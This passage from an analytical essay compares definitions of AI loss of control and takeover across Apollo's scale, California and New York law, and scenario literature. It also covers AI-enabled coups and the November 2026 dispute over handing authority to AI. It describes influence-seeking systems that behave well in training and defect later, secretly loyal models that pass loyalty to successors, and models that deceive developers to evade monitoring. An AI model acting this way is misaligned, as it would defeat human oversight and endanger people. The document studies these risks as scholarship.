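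Extinction scores 100, only 38 points more, although its estimated cost is about 390,000 times as large. Each tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 points, so even a loss of $1 million scores 41. The researchers used a logarithmic scale because the scenarios' costs differed by a factor of more than 10,000 and would otherwise have been hard to show on one graph. That is a good reason for the scale, but the scores can't be used to decide how much more effort one disaster deserves than another.

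The graph also gives every scenario equal scores for severity and persistence. The literature contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, but the graph can't show that combination. It also can't correctly place a mild but irreversible harm.

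*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests another way to think about persistence, by distinguishing failures that grow from failures that die down because other systems absorb them. If an AI system disables a port, the failure dies down if ships can use other ports while engineers rebuild the damaged one. The failure grows if the closure cuts off fuel to power stations and the loss of power stops the repairs. The initial damage could be the same in both cases, so a cost estimate made on the first day would miss the difference.

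### What a price for extinction hides

$550 trillion is about $69,000 for each of the world's eight billion people. Someone who valued each life at $10 million would put the loss at $80 quadrillion, about 145 times as much, before counting any future generations. That difference could completely change a spending decision, but it would raise the score for extinction on Apollo's scale only from 100 to 115.

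Treating extinction as a very large economic loss also obscures the main reason many people put it in its own category, which is that no one survives to rebuild or receive compensation, as people normally can after economic losses. Stix and colleagues partly address this by making strict loss of control a separate degree. They acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives.

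Pricing also affected which scenarios they included. They point out that extinction is clear-cut and easy to price, so extinction scenarios had an advantage in reaching the final 12. The share of extinction scenarios, four out of 12, is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers predict extinction, and it doesn't indicate how likely extinction is.

The study leaves out human disempowerment, the outcome closest to a takeover, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain for their method. This is understandable, since the study needed a cost for every outcome. But if AI systems permanently took all power, kept everyone alive and doubled the size of the economy, humanity would have lost control of its future, and the event would still look like a gain in purely economic terms. The definition of strict loss of control might cover this case, since it includes permanent catastrophes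 other than extinction, but the scale can't measure it.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, starts from the harm. It applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In the text of the law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model will materially contribute to one of these results:

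- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft by false pretense counts.
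3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form outside a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

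Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident that killed ten people and seriously injured 41 would exceed the threshold of 50. That threshold is a political choice, and an earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill described a threshold of more than 100 deaths. Property can be intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency and deleted data could count.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and some of these incidents are much smaller than a catastrophe. They must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes a single death or bodily injury, though the law doesn't define loss of control. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater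 catastrophic risk. The deception provision may be the law's most useful one for anyone worried about takeover, because it could warn people while they can still act.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York has passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) matches California's almost word for word, with the same thresholds, types of incident and exclusions.

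The California and New York laws differed more at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed New York's threshold for "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It listed the deadline for developers to report an incident as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had announced an enforcement unit and the state had opened registration for large developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

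The five questions show how differently the official definitions work. New York's answers are the same as California's.

| Question | EU code: loss of control | *International AI Safety Report* (2026): loss of control | California: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control? | Not specified, but people can't reliably control a model | Nobody controls the AI systems | Not specified |
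| What happens to people? | Not specified | Not specified; some experts think extinction is plausible | Death, serious injury or loss of property |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Possibly | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | Possibly |
| How fast? | Any speed | Any speed | In a single incident |
| How severe must it be to count? | Enough to affect the EU market significantly | No minimum harm, but regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | More than 50 people or $1 billion |

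### Four events under the official definitions

The database deletion, a large theft, slow job loss and a takeover give different results under these definitions. In the theft, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI held North Korea responsible, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (The Record, November 2026). A November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's investigation said the hackers had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

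The results below are the author's reading of the definitions, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Event | EU code: loss of control | *Report* (2026): loss of control | Apollo's degrees | California and New York: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a production database | Literally yes, but probably too small to be systemic | No, because regaining control was easy | Deviation | No, because the loss was too small |
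| Hackers steal $6.3 billion from Binance | Probably not; cyber offence is a closer fit | No, because people directed the theft | Probably none, despite the cost | Large enough, but probably not a listed type of incident |
| AI slowly replaces workers | No, though it might be another systemic risk | No; the *Report* treats it as a labour market risk | None, if the systems do what employers want | No, because there is no single incident |
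| AI systems take over the world | Yes, if people can't control the models | Yes | Strict if it causes extinction; less clear if people survive | Yes if one listed incident does enough harm; probably not if it is gradual |

The Binance theft is the hardest to classify. The loss was more than six times the $1 billion threshold, and the theft would score 66 on Apollo's scale, above the line for bounded loss of control. But human hackers planned and directed the operation, so it doesn't look like a cyberattack or theft that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight.

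The best argument for including the Binance theft is that the hijacked tool evaded the control of its user. The tool was Binance's own, as the security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026). Binance did lose control of it, but it seems more natural to say that the thieves took control than that the model evaded it. Even on the broader reading, the theft would count only if the tool ran on a frontier model that materially contributed to the loss, and Segal thought the other steps in the theft needed no AI.

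If an AI agent had planned and carried out the same theft without meaningful supervision, the incident would probably qualify, provided the agent ran on a frontier model. Binance's loss would have been the same, so the law distinguishes the two cases by how much people were involved. That distinction makes more sense if the law is meant to find dangerous models than if it is meant to measure harm.

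Job loss fails to qualify for a different reason. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on total employment, while other studies found falling demand for younger workers in exposed occupations. If millions of people did lose their jobs over 15 years, there might be no incident to report, and lost wages probably would not count as property damage. The systems might also work as their owners intended, in which case nobody would have lost control of them in the active sense.

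### Harms outside the single-incident rule

The single-incident rule can exclude a harm no matter how large its total. If a chatbot contributed to one death in each of 500 unrelated conversations, the death toll would be ten times the threshold, but no single incident would have killed more than one person. If an AI agent stole $50 million from each of 100 companies, the rule would cover the $5 billion loss only if a court treated the thefts as one incident. The rule would also usually exclude pollution, discrimination and the gradual loss of political influence.

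Even a sudden event, however large, counts only if it is a type of incident on the list. The exclusion for lawful federal activity could also remove some military uses of AI, which the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, makes a practical concern.

The rule has practical advantages, because a developer can usually tell when an incident has happened, investigate its model's role and report within a deadline. It would be much harder to report a change in the labour market within 15 days, or to decide which of several companies caused it. Leaving slow harms out of an incident-reporting law is therefore defensible if other laws and institutions deal with them.

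The definition covers only some forms of takeover. It would apply if a frontier model escaped its developer's control and killed thousands of people in an attack on a power grid. Reporting the incident would do little good if the model had already taken over, so the law would have to help earlier, through the risk assessments it requires of large developers. The gradual takeover that Baum describes might not produce any incident to assess until people already depend on the systems.

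## Gradual loss of human control

An AI takeover might have no decisive moment. Baum drew on the work of Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch for his gradual scenario, and both of them presented the idea as a story.

### Two early stories

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) because he doubted the stereotype of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. His first story depends on the gap between what people want and what they can measure. For example, city officials want less crime but measure reported crime. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it can reduce reported crime faster than it makes anyone safer.

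In Christiano's scenario, reported crime and actual crime fall together at first. Eventually, suppressing complaints becomes an easier way to reduce reported crime than preventing crime, and an automated police force starts doing it. People correct the measure while they understand the system, but as it grows more complex they need AI to make the corrections too. Christiano expects popular reform movements, most of them badly aimed, and he expects any state that slows down to fall behind its rivals. In this ending, which he calls a "whimper", people would get richer for a while, so even experts would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

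His other story ends with a "bang". A system that seeks influence has reason to perform well in training, because developers deploy systems that perform well. Many such systems might end up running companies, police forces and armies, and behave impeccably for years. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes so much disruption that people could not recover if automation failed as well. The systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. In a bloodless version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The decisive event in this story succeeds only because people have already come to depend on the systems.

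*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competition pushes companies to automate management with software. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can follow, and within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, on generous terms. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case for harm. By the time people agree that the companies threaten them, they depend on them for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

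Critch retells the story twice, once with software that replaces engineers before managers and once with banks and regulators that try to keep up. Both versions end the same way as the first. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting one company or one AI system might likewise change little, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

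One weakness of Critch's story is that companies faithfully serving their shareholders would have strong reason to agree on limits before the oxygen ran out. But in the story, training produced the companies' real objectives, which are opaque and which nobody deliberately chose. The story therefore relies on misalignment as well as competition, and doesn't establish that competition alone could cause extinction.

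### Decisive and accumulative risk

Both stories end with AI systems in power, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a route to existential catastrophe that doesn't require this. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

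Suppose a country can survive a ten-day blackout because its hospitals store fuel, its people trust official instructions and its neighbours send engineers. Then cyberattacks drain the hospitals' budgets, fake broadcasts destroy trust in official instructions and a trade war cuts off the neighbours. A three-day blackout might now do more damage than the ten-day one would have. An investigator who looked only at the blackout would miss most of the cause.

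Kasirzadeh's own scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. Five problems have been building up, and their initials give the scenario its name:

1. **Manipulation.** Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible.
2. **Insecurity.** Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message from someone they trust is real.
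3. **Surveillance and erosion of trust.** Democracies and dictatorships both watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves.
4. **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
5. **Rights infringement.** AI systems collect private data and single people out unfairly, often with nobody accountable.

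Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

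The scenario shows how harms can combine, but it is a poor example of a small shock. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it's unclear how much the earlier erosion contributed to the collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread across the world, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The accumulative hypothesis needs a separate argument for that, as do accounts of sudden extinction.

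Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and calls for many specialised bodies that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. She does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so the monitors would not yet know when to issue a warning.

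### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that requires neither a shock nor an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work and cooperation. They think most people underestimate the importance of this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

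People can buy things mainly because they earn wages, and they earn wages because someone needs their work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of U.S. economic output had stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending made up around 70% of output. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do others. AI could eventually compete with people at almost every cognitive task, and businesses would then need people less as workers and have less reason to cater to them as customers.

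States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect, and automated security forces would replace the soldiers who might refuse to fire.

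Culture is harder to analyse because it shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that very destructive ideas used to have a natural limit, since they tended to die out with the communities they ruined. AI systems could create and spread ideas without human hosts. A small example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, could easily start behaving similarly. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is only weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

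Competition drives the change in all three areas. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back on AI risks losing power to its rivals. Employers and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to acquire, which makes people easier to replace. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

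Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where society is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. They quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding the Earth to AI and dying out as a result, most likely between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the mechanism could be real even if the figure is far too high.

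*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reduces the argument to two steps, in which AI displaces workers and they can then no longer afford to survive. A guaranteed income would let them survive, but it would not restore the influence people had when others needed their work.

### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing the proceeds, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Governments need their citizens' cooperation when they depend on their taxes, but citizens living on government payments would depend on the government instead. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people either. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But this example shows a loss of influence, not of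 the means to survive, so it supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions' influence over one another, which people might expect to keep each in check, can also spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Many countries did eventually restrict smoking, though, so a check did work, but late. The argument is stronger if AI weakens the voters and officials who make such corrections possible.

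Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. more broadly. He accepts that gradual scenarios improve on purely technical ones, but thinks they still treat technology as the force that drives history and the public as onlookers. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that could slow it.

Jedlička draws on many examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have used collective bargaining and strikes to demand protection from AI. He notes that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the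 United States, and China's ruling party has tighter control over how companies deploy AI, so a uniform worldwide loss of control seems unlikely to him.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it is less reassuring about how the process would end. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and screenwriters could bargain because studios needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers lose that leverage as AI improves, and automated security forces could eventually stop unrest before it spread. Resistance would then work best early, when the danger is hardest to demonstrate. Conflict could also do great damage. Jedlička thinks that just expecting very advanced AI might cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

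Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still change course, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the profit lost by following it.

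### Harms that make other harms worse

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact and do more damage together than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses this idea to claim that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that their interaction will make them much worse, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cause 100 deaths by itself and medical disinformation would cause 50. Together they might cause 400, because patients who couldn't reach a doctor would follow false advice.

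Bales initially assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI agent seeks unlimited resources. Even so, he sees four ways AI could weaken society's ability to deal with problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Constant emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 stretched British hospitals. Wealthy people could protect themselves from the problems and lose interest in solving them. Disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what the problems are.

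From there he traces three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme and lasting power. Control could pass to competing AI systems that pursue narrow interests or crude targets such as economic growth. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society that had already given them much of it and was too divided to respond. In Baum's formula, those conditions would raise the probability that a given system could take over, even if it had become no more capable.

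Bales compares his method to NASA's study of ways a space mission could fail. He deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits, although he acknowledges that AI could strengthen cyber defence and that a dramatic accident could lead to better regulation. His model therefore gives reasons to investigate a polycrisis but does not estimate how likely one is.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI doesn't need to become much more capable to raise existential risk. A *risk factor* makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

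They trace several such paths from existing AI:

- An AI arms race could raise tensions between nuclear powers and tempt developers to neglect safety.
- Recommendation algorithms that spread false claims could make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic or to support action on climate change.
- Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and disinformation raises this to 1.2%. The disinformation then adds 0.2 percentage points of existential risk, even though no AI system has tried to harm anyone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how large any real effect is, and they mostly set aside AI's benefits, such as help with vaccine research. The paths they describe are plausible, but AI could raise or lower these risks overall.

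### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Most of the evidence so far consists of scenarios and historical comparisons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They studied *situational disempowerment*, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, a chatbot could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

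Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations. They mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because transcripts rarely show what users really value or what they do afterwards. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which may make disempowerment more likely but isn't itself disempowerment.

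Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users asked Claude to write romantic messages and say how long to wait before sending them. In a few cases the problems were actual rather than potential, as users sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted them because the words didn't feel like their own.

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations on which users had submitted feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started giving feedback. Users also approved of conversations with this potential at above-average rates. That fits Christiano's worry about measurable targets, since a company that trained its chatbot to win approval could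 unintentionally make it more disempowering. The higher approval could also mean that some people like to defer to AI.

The study covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it could miss dependence that builds up over months. More importantly, situational disempowerment is different from what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A worker could understand that AI had made her labour worthless and act on her own values, so that her conversations looked healthy, and still have no influence over the economy. A society could also have many confused chatbot users while people still ran every institution.

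Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams mostly followed the AI, important work would reflect human values less and less. Transcripts can show some of that deference, but not who holds power in a society. The share of corporate decisions made by AI, or a government's dependence on taxes from AI companies, would be more direct evidence of that.

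### Which scenarios are AI takeover catastrophes?

Baum's definition requires that AI systems control humanity's fate (A) and that the result be catastrophic (B). Both can happen gradually, without a decisive event.

| Scenario | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Does it count as an AI takeover catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whimper | AI systems that pursue measurable targets | They get richer at first, then face manipulation and coercion | Probably not | Gradually | Probably |
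| Bang | AI systems that seek influence | Widespread destruction, or a bloodless loss of power | No | Slow build-up, then a sudden break | Yes, if the destruction is severe |
| Production web | A network of automated companies | Everyone dies | No | Gradually | Yes |
| Perfect storm | Nobody | War and collapse | Perhaps not | Slow build-up, then rapid collapse | No, because AI systems don't gain control |
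| Relative disempowerment | Institutions that run on AI | They may live well but have little influence | Probably not | Gradually | Not unless people also suffer some other severe harm |
| Absolute disempowerment | Institutions that run on AI | They struggle to survive | Probably not | Gradually | Yes |

The perfect storm and relative disempowerment are the most useful test cases. The perfect storm could be an existential catastrophe that AI helped cause, but it does not meet A because no AI system controls the outcome. Relative disempowerment meets A, and Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. It could therefore be an existential catastrophe without being an AI takeover catastrophe, since B requires severe harm beyond the loss of control.

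Of Bales's three routes, extreme power for a few people does not meet A, because people are still in control. A seizure of power by AI systems and a gradual loss of control to them both meet A, but they meet B only if they also cause severe harm. The risk factors that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe are not takeovers, though some could make a takeover more likely.

These accounts also make it harder to separate present harms from existential risks. A fake video that disrupts an election harms voters now, and on Kasirzadeh's account it may also leave the country less able to survive a later shock. She concludes that it is a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate subjects, but accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. A biased hiring system could do serious harm, treating thousands of people unjustly, without making a collapse any more likely. None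 of these researchers has measured how much the other harms contribute to existential risk, which matters to anyone deciding where to spend money.

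## People seizing power with AI, or handing it over

People could choose to use AI to take power from everyone else, or choose to give power to AI systems, whereas in most accounts of gradual disempowerment nobody chooses the outcome. Either choice could leave most of humanity with as little say as an AI takeover would.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

A president who wants to close parliament by force needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. Leaders could openly deploy systems that obey them and ignore the law. A few people in a company or government might also have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

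The systems could also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning they behave normally until they have a chance to help a particular person or group seize power. For example, an army might buy drones from ten contractors that all use the same AI model. A conspiracy among human officers would have to recruit hundreds of people, any of whom could expose it, but a few engineers with access to the model's training might be able to corrupt every drone. Secretly loyal models could also help train their successors and pass the loyalty on.

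In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list human takeover separately from AI takeover. They write that hackers could seize an automated army, and that a leading company might build one from scratch. They also describe how a country or company could dominate the others economically, without a coup.

In their toy model, an economy's size at time *t* is *e*<sup>*t*²</sup>, so its growth rate keeps rising. An economy one unit of time ahead has size *e*<sup>(*t*+1)²</sup>, which is *e*<sup>2*t*+1</sup> times as large. That ratio is about 2.7 at *t* = 0, 20 at *t* = 1 and 150 at *t* = 2, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would stay constant. The model shows how a small lead could become decisive, but not that it would, because it assumes that the follower never catches up by copying the leader's technology.

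### Why a coup could last as long as an AI takeover

Dictatorships usually end because the dictator dies, supporters defect, the public revolts or a foreign power intervenes. AI could make each of these less of a threat. Automated police could put down revolts, and surveillance could identify dissenters early. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

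Even a permanent dictatorship of this kind would not meet part A of Baum's definition, because a human would still decide what happened to humanity. But if the dictator died and the AI systems kept enforcing his last orders, with no living person able to change them, humanity's fate would depend on the systems. The situation would then meet part A, even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone.

A coup could also cause an AI takeover much sooner. People plotting in secret can't ask courts, the press or most of their own engineers to check the systems they rely on, and they have to trust those systems with weapons. If the systems were misaligned, they might end up with the power the plotters had seized.

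### Can alignment make a coup easier?

A coup that goes to plan needs AI systems that do what the plotters want, and getting AI systems to do what people want is also the usual aim of alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that some ways of reducing the risk of AI takeover therefore increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They have in mind future systems that are better than people at virtually every intellectual task and powerful enough to dominate humanity. Their argument has four main premises:

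1. If such a system is misaligned, it may well take power, because power helps with most goals.
2. If it is aligned with a particular group, that group can use it to dominate everyone else.
3. Without alignment, nobody could reliably use the system for a long and complicated plan such as a coup.
4. Many current alignment techniques give fine control over a system's behaviour to whoever applies them, whatever their aims.

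The fourth premise turns a conceptual worry into a practical one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. The method works just as well if they prefer answers that help a dictator. The developers of a related method, constitutional AI, acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. A model's developers, or thieves who stole it, could also overwrite its safety training with a little more training.

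The best reply is that alignment doesn't have to mean obedience. A system could be aligned with everyone's interests, and would then refuse to help a few people dominate the rest. If it had the capabilities assumed in the argument, it could probably resist their attempts to force it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this is possible in principle, so they call the problem a trade-off that depends on the techniques people use, not an unavoidable dilemma.

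They doubt that the reply would be enough in practice, because plotters with access to a model could retrain it before it could resist. Another difficulty is *corrigibility*, which means that a system lets people correct it. This is a common goal in AI safety because people may need to fix a system whose goals have turned out wrong, but it could also let the wrong people change goals that were right. A system that resisted every change would be harder to misuse but more dangerous if misaligned. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to a model's goals might ease this conflict, as long as nobody could bypass them.

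Some measures could avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. They also expect that both risks would be reduced by less racing between developers, outside risk assessments and clearer liability for harm. It is harder to predict the effect of publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Publication would let more people misuse the model, but it would also make it more difficult for a few people to monopolise the technology.

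Giving priority to AI takeover can make another catastrophe more likely, and a fair ranking has to account for that added risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alignment technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the two can't both happen, the combined risk falls from 12% to 9%. The technique is still worth using if the outcomes are about equally bad, but a funder who looked only at takeover would think it had removed six percentage points of risk when it had removed three.

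### The November 2026 dispute

In an AI-enabled coup, people fight to keep control of AI, but some people who build AI expect humanity to give that control up. In an October 2026 lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that he urged the audience to reject it. He said people share the view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. In November he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own.

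The argument became a public dispute on November 25, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, some employees believed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, once it was safe. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

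Supporters of handing power to AI compare it to adopting self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison is reasonable for tasks with a clear measure of success and many chances to test it. It works less well for governing, because people disagree about what a good government should achieve, and nobody can test a permanent handover repeatedly.

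Mills also quoted executives at rival companies, who had spoken before the article appeared and had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

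Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination any more than it would justify autocracy. He said the article confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from beginning to end.

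Amodei thought automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software was often desirable and could save many lives, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. But he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including AI that develops more powerful AI with little supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

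Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI, though he has also said that they would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit.

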